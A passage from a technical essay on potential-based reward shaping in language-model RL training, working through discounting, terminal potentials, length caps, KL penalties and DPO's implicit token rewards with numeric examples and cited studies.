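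A potential can be any function of the state, so the g inside the prediction does no harm. But suppose g is 0.99, the task uses γ = 1, and the trainer copies 0.99 into the shaping term. If the predictions are exact after the first token, every later token earns 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. A potential meant to reward progress towards the end now pays the model to keep writing. Using 1 in the shaping term removes the problem. (The paper proposes this use of the potential but does not train a model with it.)

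### Plain differences can reward stalling

Setting g = 1 gives the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the form RED uses. For a response of T tokens with a terminal potential of 0, each intermediate Φ(sₜ) enters the discounted sum with weight γᵗ⁻¹ and leaves it with weight γᵗ. The shaping rewards therefore add up to

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γᵀ⁻²Φ(s_T₋₁)].

The first term is the same for every response to the prompt. The second term grows with the number of tokens at which the text so far has a high potential.

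Suppose γ is 0.9 and the reward model's reading is 0 for the prompt and 3 after the first token. The language model can end the response with its next token, for a final score of 1. It can also write ten filler tokens first, which change neither the reading nor the final score.

| Reward | Return if the model stops at once | Return with ten filler tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Sparse plus Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 1.20 | 2.37 |
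| Sparse plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.90 | 0.31 |

Under the sparse reward, the model should stop. With plain differences, the last token brings a loss of 2, because the final score of 1 replaces a reading of 3. Each filler token postpones that loss, and discounting makes a later loss smaller, so stalling helps whenever the final score will be lower than the current reading. With the correct form, each filler token receives a reward of 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3, which removes the advantage of stalling.

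### Earlier credit is worth more

A sum-preserving split has the same problem, whether or not we call it shaping, because moving a positive reward earlier raises its discounted value. Take γ = 0.9 and two ten-token responses that differ from the first token onward. One scores 1.0, and the split puts all its credit on the last token. The other scores 0.8, with all its credit on the first token.

| Response | Return, sparse reward | Return, split reward |
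|---|---|---|
| Score 1.0, credit on the last token | 0.9⁹ × 1.0 = 0.387 | 0.387 |
| Score 0.8, credit on the first token | 0.9⁹ × 0.8 = 0.310 | 0.800 |

Each split adds up to the right score, but the worse response now has about twice the return of the better one. Any response that scores above 0.387 and gets its credit on the first token would have a higher return than the one that scores 1.0.

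If the second response has a potential of 0.8 after each of its first nine tokens, and 0 at the prompt and at the end, the plain differences move its credit to the first token. The extra term in the formula for plain differences is then 0.1 × 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁸) = 0.490, which equals the whole error, the gap between 0.800 and 0.310.

A discount of 0.9 per token is severe, but values much closer to 1 have similar effects on long responses. This table gives the factor by which the return multiplies a reward on the last token:

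| γ | 10 tokens | 500 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.914 | 0.007 | less than 0.00001 |
| 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.607 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.951 | 0.368 |

At γ = 0.99, a point of credit on the first token of a 500-token response is worth about 151 times as much as a point on the last.

### Two corrections

One correction is to use γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with the same γ as the return. If the potential is 0.8 after each of the first nine tokens of the response that scores 0.8, the first token earns 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, each of the next eight earns 0.72 − 0.8 = −0.08, and the last earns 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. The discounted sum is 0.310, the same as under the sparse reward, because the eight negative rewards offset the extra return from giving credit early. The response that scores 1.0 has a potential of 0 throughout, so its return stays at 0.387.

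The other correction keeps the split's shares but shrinks each credit by the discount it escapes. In a response of T tokens, token aₜ receives

γᵀ⁻¹⁻ᵗ × dₜ

instead of dₜ. The return multiplies this by γᵗ, so every credit ends up with the same factor, γᵀ⁻¹, which is also the factor on the sparse reward. In the example, the credit of 0.8 on the first token becomes 0.9⁹ × 0.8 = 0.310. The credit of 1.0 on the last token stays as it is and contributes 0.387 to the return.

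A drawback of rescaling is that the trainer must know T. If the same first token led to a twenty-token response with the same score and shares, its reward would be 0.108 instead of 0.310. The reward therefore depends on later tokens, even if the original credits did not, and this can mislead a learner that uses only the reward-to-go. The potential form avoids this problem as long as Φ depends only on the prefix.

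Rescaling also requires the credits to add up to the score exactly. With γ = 1, the total can be off by a constant c(x) that depends only on the prompt without causing harm. After rescaling, that error becomes γᵀ⁻¹c(x), which varies with response length. RED's totals are too low by the reading for the prompt, so a trainer would have to set the prompt's potential to 0 before rescaling.

The general condition for a prefix-only split to be potential-based shaping is now

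d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + … = γᵀ⁻¹R(x, y) + c(x), for every complete response y to x.

A trainer can always meet the condition by adjusting the last token's reward, as when γ = 1, but the adjustment can be large. If the first token of the 0.8 response keeps its full credit, the last token must receive −1.265 to bring the return back to 0.310. For a 500-token response at γ = 0.99, offsetting one point on the first token requires deducting about 151 points from the last. The theoretical guarantee still holds, but the resulting reward is even more concentrated at the end than the sparse reward it replaces.

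### The discounted target is not the reward model's ranking

Both corrections preserve the discounted sparse return, which may rank responses differently from the reward model. At γ = 0.9, a ten-token response that scores 1.0 has a discounted return of 0.387, while a twenty-token response that scores 2.0 has a discounted return of 0.270, so the discounted return ranks the lower-scoring response higher.

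An even split gives every token in both responses 0.1. The responses' returns become 0.651 and 0.878, so the one with the higher score again has the higher return. This split violates policy invariance, but here it matches the reward model's ranking better than a split that preserves policy invariance would.

The discounted target also depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. If both scores were 5 lower, the sparse returns would be −1.55 for the shorter response and −0.41 for the longer one, so the longer response would have the higher return.

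### Which values people use

The main methods for splitting a reward model's score across tokens avoid these problems in practice by training with γ = 1, although their theory does not always specify this value.

| Method | γ in the theory | γ in the reported training |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Based Credit | 1 in the proposition | 1 |
| SCAR | Any γ in the theorem, 1 in the proof | 1 |
| RED | Below 1 in the definitions, general γ in the shaping proof | 1 |

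Chan and colleagues used TRL, an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning, and list γ = 1 for all three of their tasks (film reviews, summaries and dialogue). Cao and colleagues built on TRL for two tasks and on a separate public codebase for summarisation. They also used γ = 1 throughout, which they describe as the typical choice for text generation. Their theorem would be false for a smaller γ, because the credit assigned by Shapley values could fall in the same place as in the ten-token example.

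RED's formula and sample code use the undiscounted difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the proof uses γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The two agree only when γ = 1. Li and colleagues use that value for all their datasets and base models, but their definitions require γ to be less than 1. They also set λ to 0.95, but λ controls how the algorithm estimates advantages and does not discount the objective.

Researchers commonly use discounts below 1 when training agents for games and robotics. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write reward functions for small agents in grid worlds and simulated robot tasks, then trained the agents with PPO at γ = 0.99. They note that the generated rewards lack the discount correction, so policy invariance isn't guaranteed. Even a one-time bonus, which can't accumulate, can change which behaviour is best.

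Wang and colleagues' results show that rewards without the guarantee can help a great deal or do harm. In one grid world, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% after the language model revised its reward function using feedback from short training runs. In another, where the agent has to avoid lava, a reward function written in one attempt lowered average success from 64.4% to 38.2%. The experiments do not isolate the effect of the missing discount. They mostly revealed other faults, such as bonuses that piled up without the agent finishing the task.

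If a designer gives an agent a bonus of 0.2 for picking up a key, a typical hand-made reward, and takes it back when the agent reaches the goal 100 steps later, discounting prevents the two from cancelling. At γ = 0.99, the deduction is worth only 0.073 at the time of the pickup, so 0.127 of the bonus remains. The correct form adds 0.198 at the pickup, subtracts 0.002 for each step in between, and subtracts 0.2 at the goal, so the discounted sum is exactly zero.

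For language-model agents, a trainer must also decide whether γ applies to each token or each turn. In a 64-turn programming attempt like those in Zhang's survey, a reward on the last turn keeps 53% of its value with γ = 0.99 per turn, but almost nothing with γ = 0.99 per token. The shaping term has to follow the same schedule as the return. If the return is discounted once per turn, token rewards within a turn should be plain differences in potential, and γ should appear only in the step that crosses into the next turn.

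## What has to happen at the end of a response?

When the shaping term uses the same discount as the return, the potentials in the middle of a run cancel, and only those of the first and last states remain. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what the last one does when a run stops after finitely many steps. For a run through states s₀ to s_N with original return U, the shaped return is

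U + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

As before, subtracting Φ(s₀) doesn't change which policy is best. But the learner's actions determine the final state, so γᴺΦ(s_N) is an extra reward for ending in one state rather than another.

In Grześ's example, a learner in a state with potential 0 chooses between two actions that each end the run. The first gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state with potential 1000. The second gives 100 and leads to a state with potential 10. Without shaping, the second action is better. With shaping, the returns are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the first action has the higher return once γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 1, the learner gets 1000 for the wrong action and 110 for the right one.

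Grześ says that Ng and colleagues restricted the shaping rewards for acting in a goal state but did not consider the goal state's own potential. That potential matters because it affects the shaping reward for the step into the goal.

### Where the zero has to go

Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward for the final step to zero. This removes Φ(s_N), but it also removes the subtraction of Φ(s_N₋₁). The shaping rewards then sum to γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁) − Φ(s₀), so the same problem occurs one step earlier.

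The remedy is to set the potential to 0 wherever a run stops. The final step then earns −Φ(s_N₋₁) in shaping reward, which cancels whatever potential the run had built up. A state where some runs stop can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. When γ = 1, all endings can instead share any other constant. When γ < 1, a shared nonzero constant C would add γᴺC to the return, an amount that depends on the run's length N.

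For the two-token example, suppose a trainer uses a second scorer, which rates how friendly a text sounds, as the potential. It gives 0 for the prompt, 0.6 after A and 1.8 after B. For finished responses it gives 1 for AD and 0 for the other three. With γ = 1, the totals are:

| Response | Original score | Friendliness left in place at the end | Last shaping reward set to 0 | Φ = 0 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
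| AC | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| AD | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| BC | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| BD | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

If the trainer leaves the friendliness score in place at the end, AD becomes the best response. Setting the last shaping reward to 0 makes BD the best, because nothing takes back the 1.8 that B earned. With a terminal potential of 0, C after A receives 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 and D receives 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so C keeps its lead of 0.5. (A leftover potential equal to the score itself would double every total, which is how Attention Based Credit reaches 2R without changing the optimum.)

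*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward with a leftover of this kind. An automatic check decides whether the answer is correct, and a trained model rates the reasoning with a number q between 0 and 1. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns 0.8 + 0.2q. A policy that is optimal for this reward still answers correctly wherever a correct answer exists, so it is also optimal for the check alone. The reverse does not hold, although Theorem 5.1 of the paper claims that the reward preserves the set of optimal policies. Two correct responses to the same prompt with q = 0.5 and q = 0.9 tie under the check alone but earn 0.90 and 0.98 under the new reward, so a policy that writes the first can be optimal for the check but not for the new reward.

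A trained network will not automatically output 0 for a finished response. Bahrpeyma notes that anyone who learns the potential has to set it to 0 there explicitly. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) does this by defining the potential as 0 for terminal states and as the network's rescaled output for all others.

In text generation, the deduction has to go on the token that ends the response. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* describes an older summarisation program that always samples 48 tokens and then replaces everything after the end-of-sequence token with padding. If such a program put the deduction at the last padded position and training ignored padding, the deduction would be lost and the response's total reward would still include the leftover potential.

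### The last token's reward can mislead early training

Taking back the potential can make the final step look very good or very bad in isolation. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained small agents to cross a grid through a gap in a line of lava. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start, and was set to 0 when the agent ended at the goal or in the lava. With straight-line distance, a step into the lava halfway along earned a shaping reward of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12.

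Falling into the lava was never optimal, because the discounted shaping rewards have the same total for either ending. But an untrained agent hasn't learned this. During the first 500,000 training steps, 53% of attempts ended in lava with this potential, compared with 22.5% without shaping. With a narrower field of view, the figures were 58% and 19%.

The same thing could happen in text when a reward model gives negative scores to unfinished responses. Ending the response subtracts the last score, so the end-of-sequence token earns a positive shaping reward however poor the text is. If the score is high, the token earns a negative shaping reward. Müller and Kudenko keep their potential below 0.9 for this reason, so that reaching a goal worth 1 always earns a positive total reward.

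When γ = 1, a trainer can freely add the same constant to every potential before the end of the response, including the prompt's. This changes only the last token's reward, and by the same amount in every response.

### What the split must add up to

Whether a response ends with an end-of-sequence token or at a length cap, the potential has to be 0. What differs is the amount that the original reward pays, and the split has to match that amount, which is not always the reward model's score. With γ = 1, the requirements are:

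| How the response ends | Original total | Sum of the token rewards |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-sequence token | R | R + c(x) |
| Length cap, trainer scores the cut-off text | R for the cut-off text | R for the cut-off text + c(x) |
| Length cap, fixed penalty replaces the score | −1, for example | −1 + c(x) |
| Penalty p for excess length, subtracted from the score | R − p | R − p + c(x) |

The constant c(x) must be the same in every row for a given prompt. Otherwise the split would favour one way of ending over another.

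Many trainers avoid scoring cut-off text. Lambert warns that when a model often hits the length cap, the reward model has to score unfamiliar text, which makes its scores unpredictable. He recommends scoring only responses with an end-of-sequence token and penalising the others. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* calls this the "EOS trick" and uses a penalty of −1, while *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) suggests a large negative number such as −10.

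Suppose a trainer uses RED, which rewards each token by the change in the reward model's score, and a response that reaches the length cap should receive a total of −1. The prompt scores 0, and the response scores 3 just before its last token. The earlier tokens have already received a total of 3, so the last token must receive −1 − 3 = −4. If the program gives the last token −1 instead, the total is 2, and the unfinished response receives more reward than a finished one that scores 1.5.

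The trainer could instead cancel all the earlier rewards and leave only the −1. The total would be right, but each earlier token's reward would depend on whether the response later ran over the limit, which can mislead a learner that uses the reward-to-go.

In SCAR's summarisation runs, Cao and colleagues replace the reward model's score with −1 when a summary exceeds 53 tokens, and they put the full weight on the Shapley shares. Their proof relies on those shares adding up to the score, but they do not specify what happens to the shares when −1 replaces it. If a cut-off summary's shares add up to 3, subtracting 1 leaves a total of 2. To keep the guarantee, the program has to bring the total to −1, which it could do by adding −4 to the last token's reward.

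A correct split also preserves a badly chosen penalty. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* lists scores for several summaries of one post. A finished summary from the model before reinforcement learning scores −3.42, and the human-written reference scores −1.66. Running over the length limit scores −1, which is higher than both. The trained model's summary scores 2.87, so finishing with a good summary is still best, but a model that can't yet write one can score higher by continuing until it reaches the limit. A penalty of −10 would remove that incentive for this post.

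*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes two other penalties. ThinkPrune gives zero reward to any response over a cutoff and tightens the cutoff between rounds of training, so the position of the zero potential has to move with it. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, applies a penalty that grows as a response runs further past a threshold. A trainer can spread this penalty over tokens without affecting the guarantee by giving each token past the threshold the amount it adds to the penalty. That amount depends only on the number of tokens so far, so it is prefix-only.

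A trainer can also ignore cut-off responses. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a run in which about 40% of responses hit an 8,000-token limit early in training. These responses received a reward of 0 even if the model would have reached the right answer with more tokens, which the report describes as a possible source of bias. Skywork's developers tried masking the advantages of these responses so that they don't affect the update. How the reward is split across the tokens of a masked response then makes no difference. However, masking changes the objective, because the model is no longer penalized for running over the limit.

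### Responses that training interrupts

A length cap may also be a convenience for the trainer rather than part of the task. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) separate the two cases in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. If the task really ends at the limit, the value afterwards is 0, and the learner needs to know how much time remains. A language model can infer this from the number of tokens so far, as long as the cap stays fixed. If the run could have continued, the trainer should add an estimate of the return still to come, which is called bootstrapping. *Gymnasium* (2024), a paper on a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, calls the first case termination and the second truncation.

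This distinction explains an apparent conflict over the zero rule. Grześ requires a potential of 0 wherever a run stops, including at time limits. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave the potential in place at their limit of 324 steps, because they treat it as truncation. Their method is also correct if the estimate added at the cut is V − Φ, the value under the shaped reward:

[U + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)] + γᴺ[V(s_N) − Φ(s_N)] = U + γᴺV(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

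The estimate cancels the leftover potential. Without it, because they use γ = 0.99, the error at their limit would be at most γ³²⁴, or about 4%, of the largest potential. With γ = 1, as in most language-model training, the whole potential would remain.

Suppose training interrupts the two-token responses after the first token and uses friendliness as the potential. Under the coin-flip policy, V is 1.25 after A and 0.5 after B.

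| First token | Shaping reward so far | Total if the trainer adds 0 | Total if the trainer adds V | Total if the trainer adds V − Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.85 | 1.25 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 |

Only V − Φ ranks A above B. A value model that learns from the shaped rewards will approach V − Φ during training. One that learned from the original scores estimates V, so the trainer has to subtract Φ from its output.

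Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that subtracting the potential Φ from the value estimate V makes the shaped and unshaped updates identical. PPO's advantage estimator is built from one-step errors, r + γV(s′) − V(s). Replacing r with r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and V with V − Φ, leaves each error unchanged. For the updates to match exactly, the potential must be 0 at true endings, the value estimate at a time limit must be correct, and the program must not rescale the rewards.

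The value model's starting point also matters. Trainers often initialise it from the reward model. If Φ is that same reward model's score, as in RED, the equivalent starting estimate under the shaped rewards is the score minus Φ, which is 0 everywhere.

*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a training method that interrupts responses. Responses may run to 24,000 tokens, but the method updates the language model after every window of 8,000, whether or not the response has finished. At the cut, it sets V(s_N) = V(s_N₋₁), on the assumption that the last token did not change the value. The method uses no shaping, but if a trainer added shaping with γ = 1 and applied the same assumption to V − Φ, the one-step error for the last token in the window would be Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁) instead of 0. That token would receive credit for the change in potential with no later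 deduction.

The estimator passes this mistake back to earlier tokens, multiplying it by 0.95 for each token at the paper's settings, so about half of it remains 14 tokens earlier. Assuming that V stays constant and then subtracting the current Φ removes the mistake.

### Episodes of several turns

In a conversation or a programming task, the model writes several responses, with a user's reply or a program's output in between. The episode ends only after the last turn, and the potential has to be 0 at that point. *HarnessMDP* includes this condition in its definition of the shaped reward, and Kang and colleagues satisfy it in the conversations they study.

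A training program that treats every turn as a complete response might set the potential to 0 at the end of each turn and use its normal value at the start of the next. Each turn's shaping rewards would then add up to minus the potential at the start of that turn. Suppose one conversation earns a final reward of 1 and has potentials of 0.4 and 0.6 at the start of its second and third turns, while another earns 0.5 and has a potential of 0.1 at both points. If the potential at the prompt is 0, the returns are 0 and 0.3. The worse conversation gets the higher return because the program penalises the better one for making more progress.

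The user's replies can also change the potential. Suppose it is 0.3 when the model finishes asking a question and 0.7 once the user has answered. If the program counts only changes during the model's own tokens, it leaves out the increase of 0.4 but later still subtracts the full 0.7, so asking the useful question lowers the return by 0.4. The program can avoid this by treating the reply as part of the transition that follows the last token of the turn. That token's shaping reward is then the potential after the reply minus the potential before the token, with the discount applied as usual. The theorem allows this because the next state may depend on chance.

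A terminal potential of 0 does not protect against errors in the potential when a method uses potential differences as advantages instead of rewards. *PGPO* (2026), a method for training multi-turn agents, estimates potentials from groups of attempts and turns the one-step differences into an advantage signal. A later reward can offset an earlier one in the return, but an advantage applies only to its own step. If the potential is too high in some state, the actions that lead there get too much credit, and a deduction at the end of the episode does not correct this.

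## Does the guarantee survive the KL penalty?

The examples so far have left out the KL penalty that most RLHF programs subtract from the score. The reference model, π_ref, is usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the responses the model writes. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. For a prompt x, the objective is

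J(π) = E[R(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The 1999 theorem doesn't directly cover the KL-penalised objective, because it assumes that rewards are fixed functions of the states and the action, while the penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) states the penalised objective but still cites the theorem to claim that shaping leaves the optimum unchanged. That conclusion is correct for potentials that are 0 at the end of the response, but it needs its own proof. Some other reward changes that are safe without the penalty are no longer safe with it.

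### The target is a spread of responses

Without the penalty, the best policy in the two-token example always writes AC. With it, the best policy gives every response some probability:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this equation for R and substituting the result into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*),

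as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

Let the reference model be the coin-flip policy, which writes each response 25% of the time, and let β be 0.5. The optimal policy then writes AC 61% of the time, AD 22%, BD 10% and BC 7%.

A change to the reward can therefore alter the target even if AC still has the highest return. The odds between two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(score gap/β), so changing any gap changes the odds. If the reference model gives every response some probability, two rewards have the same target exactly when their totals differ by a constant c(x) that depends only on the prompt. The bonus of 0.4 for writing D, which was harmless earlier because AC kept the highest return, now lowers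 the odds of C over D after A from 2.7 to 1.2.

The two definitions of "optimal" also agree under the KL penalty. Without the penalty, a bonus of 0.3 for writing C after B changed the best choice only in a state that the best policy never reached. The penalised optimum reaches that state 17% of the time, so the bonus changes the policy under either definition.

### Why the potential still cancels

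Shaping with a terminal potential of 0 lowers every policy's expected return by Φ(s₀). It doesn't change the KL penalty, which depends only on the policy and the reference model. J therefore falls by the same amount for every policy, so the same policy still maximises it.

A second proof follows the potential through the next-token probabilities. With a KL penalty, the optimal values satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV(s′)

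V(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

with V = 0 at the end of the response. This V is a "soft" value, because a smooth average takes the place of the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation. The optimal policy is

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Σ_b π_ref(b|s) exp(Q(s, b)/β).

Now add the shaping reward and work backwards from the end, where V and Φ are both 0. If the new value of the next state is V(s′) − Φ(s′), then

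Q′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Every exponential in state s is multiplied by exp(−Φ(s)/β). This factor is the same for all tokens, so it cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction and leaves the probabilities unchanged. It also comes out of the sum in V, so the new value of s is V(s) − Φ(s), and the same argument then applies to the previous token. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the same cancellation in terms of logits, the raw numbers that a softmax turns into probabilities. A potential shifts all the logits in a state equally.

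*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves this for an objective that rewards randomness, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference model. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) proves it for any reference policy that gives every action some probability. Its proof assumes γ < 1, but the backward argument also works at γ = 1 because every response ends.

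Under the KL penalty, a potential left over at the end of a response distorts the response's odds even when it is too small to change the ranking. It multiplies the odds by exp(Φ/β), so at β = 0.05 a leftover potential of 0.1 multiplies them by 7.4.

Attention and Shapley shares keep the right target as long as their totals match the scores, because J then stays the same for every policy. However, the penalty makes future-dependent rewards more likely to lead to the wrong policy if a learner uses only the reward-to-go. After A, C's lead in reward-to-go was only 0.15 under the Shapley shares and 0.25 under the even split. With the penalty, such a learner would settle on odds for C over D of about 1.3 under the Shapley shares and 1.6 under the even split, instead of 2.7.

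### Doubling the reward halves β

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant was the simplest safe change, but *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) restricts that claim to learning without regularisation such as the KL penalty. With the penalty, π* depends on R and β only through the ratio R/β, so doubling R has the same effect as halving β, and scaling both by the same factor leaves π* unchanged.

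With equal reference probabilities, a score gap of 0.5 and β = 0.5, the better response has odds of exp(1), or about 2.7. Doubling the scores raises the odds to exp(2), or about 7.4. The whole distribution becomes more concentrated:

| Response | Reference model | Target, original scores | Target, doubled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 25% | 60.8% | 85.1% |
| AD | 25% | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| BC | 25% | 6.7% | 1.0% |
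| BD | 25% | 10.1% | 2.3% |

The divergence from the reference model rises from 0.34 to 0.87. A model that always wrote AC would have a divergence of 1.39.

This matters for any split that adds dense reward on top of the full sparse score. In its unmixed form, Attention Based Credit gives a total reward of 2R. Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy is unchanged, but with it the language model trains towards the optimal policy for a coefficient of β/2. Adding RED's rewards to the full score has the same effect, because the total is 2R minus the reward model's score for the prompt alone, which is the same for every response to that prompt. In general, if the added rewards sum to wR, the effective coefficient is β/(1 + w).

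A trainer can compensate by multiplying β by 1 + w, or mix the two rewards with weights that sum to 1. Li and colleagues do the latter, which leaves the penalised target unchanged for every w.

An experiment that compares dense-plus-sparse training with sparse training at the same β in effect compares two penalty strengths. If the dense-plus-sparse version scores higher, part of the gain may come from a weaker penalty that lets the model move further from the reference model.

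### Token rewards inside a preference-trained model

The formula for π* also works in reverse. Given an optimal policy, one can recover the reward:

R(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It replaces R in the standard reward-model loss with β log(π/π_ref). The unknown term β log Z(x) is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards.

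The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the recovered reward comes already divided into token rewards. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what these are. With γ = 1, for each token,

β log [π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s),

where V* is the soft value from the proof above. The log-ratio is the true reward plus a potential difference.

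In the example, V* is 1.055 at the prompt, 1.310 after A and 0.510 after B. The log-ratios are:

| Response | First token | Second token | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.255 | 0.190 | 0.445 | 1.5 |
| AD | 0.255 | −0.310 | −0.055 | 1.0 |
| BC | −0.545 | −0.110 | −0.655 | 0.4 |
| BD | −0.545 | 0.090 | −0.455 | 0.6 |

Every total is 1.055 below the score, and C is still 0.5 ahead of D after A. This is RED's construction with the soft value in place of the reward model's output.

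The soft value equals β log E[exp(R/β)], where the expectation is over the reference model's continuations of the text so far. As β grows, the soft value approaches the average score, and the token rewards approach RUDDER's optimal redistribution for the reference policy. As β shrinks, the soft value approaches the best achievable score. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of prefix value, with the policy that sampled the responses as the reference. It proves that the differences between successive prefix values add up to R minus a term that depends only on the prompt.

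Rafailov and colleagues call two token rewards equivalent if they differ by Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for some potential Φ. They prove that every token reward is equivalent to one of the form β log(π/π_ref), so DPO can represent any token reward up to shaping.

Their definition sets no condition at the end of the response. Without one, all prefix-only rewards would be equivalent, even one with the harmful bonus of 0.6 for D. Their theorem adds the condition that V* = 0 at all terminal states.

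With Φ = 0 at the end, the class contains exactly the token rewards that share a target π*. If r₁ and r₂ have the same π*, the left side of the log-ratio equation is the same for both. Subtracting one equation from the other gives r₂ − r₁ = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ = V₁ − V₂ is the difference between their soft values. Both soft values are 0 at the end, so Φ is too.

### When the trained model is not exactly optimal

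Real DPO training stops short of the optimum and sees only a sample of preferences. Its log-ratios are still an exact split of some score, because every language model that gives each token some probability is optimal for some reward, as Rafailov and colleagues point out. That score is the model's implicit reward,

R̂(x, y) = β log [π_DPO(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

The guarantee applies to R̂, and it carries over to R only if the two differ by a constant for each prompt. If the trained model writes C after A with probability 0.60 instead of the optimal 0.73, the log-ratios put C ahead of D by 0.20 rather than 0.5. Small errors can also add up over a long response. For example, an error of 0.01 per token comes to 3 over 300 tokens.

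*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives reason to expect such errors. It compares implicit reward models with ordinary ones trained from the same language model, on the same data, with the same loss. The implicit models rely more on superficial features of the tokens and often generalise worse, particularly when the wording differs from the training data.

The evidence that log-ratios give credit to the right tokens is limited. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38k to 250k, and changed "entry level" to "management". The log-ratios of a DPO-trained model with 2.8 billion parameters singled out the altered words, but they show only a few such examples and call for larger studies. How credit is divided among tokens also depends on when training stops. According to *Se-DPO* (2026), the tokens with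 the largest implicit rewards change during DPO training and overlap only partly with those at the final checkpoint.

### Using the log-ratios in a second training run

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) trains a DPO model and then uses its log-ratios as token rewards for PPO. The method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), gives each token a reward of 0.05 × log(π_DPO/π_ref), adds a reward model's score at the last token, and subtracts a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01.

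The log-ratios alone would give this second run the target

π_ref × (π_DPO/π_ref)⁵, rescaled to sum to 1,

because 0.05/0.01 = 5. If the two coefficients were equal, the target would be the DPO model itself, and PPO would have nothing new to find.

Adding the score changes the target again. The DPO stage used β = 0.1, so if its model were exactly optimal, the token rewards would add up to half the score R, minus a constant. If the reward model had learned the same score, the total reward would be 1.5R minus that constant. RTO would then be potential-based shaping plus a rescaling of the reward, and the rescaling would be equivalent to lowering the KL coefficient from 0.01 to about 0.0067.

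Zhong and colleagues also tested a version, RS-PPO, that subtracts the sum of the log-ratio rewards at the last token, so each response's total is the reward model's score. This is potential-based shaping no matter how bad the DPO model is, because each log-ratio depends only on the text up to that token. In the example with the undertrained model, C would again be 0.5 ahead of D.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each reward and measured win rates on two benchmarks where an automatic judge compares answers. The win rates below are adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

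| Reward | Total for a response | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | Score from an 8B reward model | 19.5% | 16.2% |
| RTO's rewards, all moved to the last token | Score from a 1B reward model + log-ratios | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| RTO | Score from a 1B reward model + log-ratios | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| RS-PPO | Score from a 1B reward model | 27.5% | 19.2% |

The second and third rows have the same totals and therefore the same target, so the gap of 6 to 7 points comes from the timing of the rewards. RS-PPO performs about as well as RTO, which supports the paper's claim that the log-ratios help mainly by shaping the reward, not by changing its total. The comparison with ordinary PPO is less controlled because that run used a different reward model.

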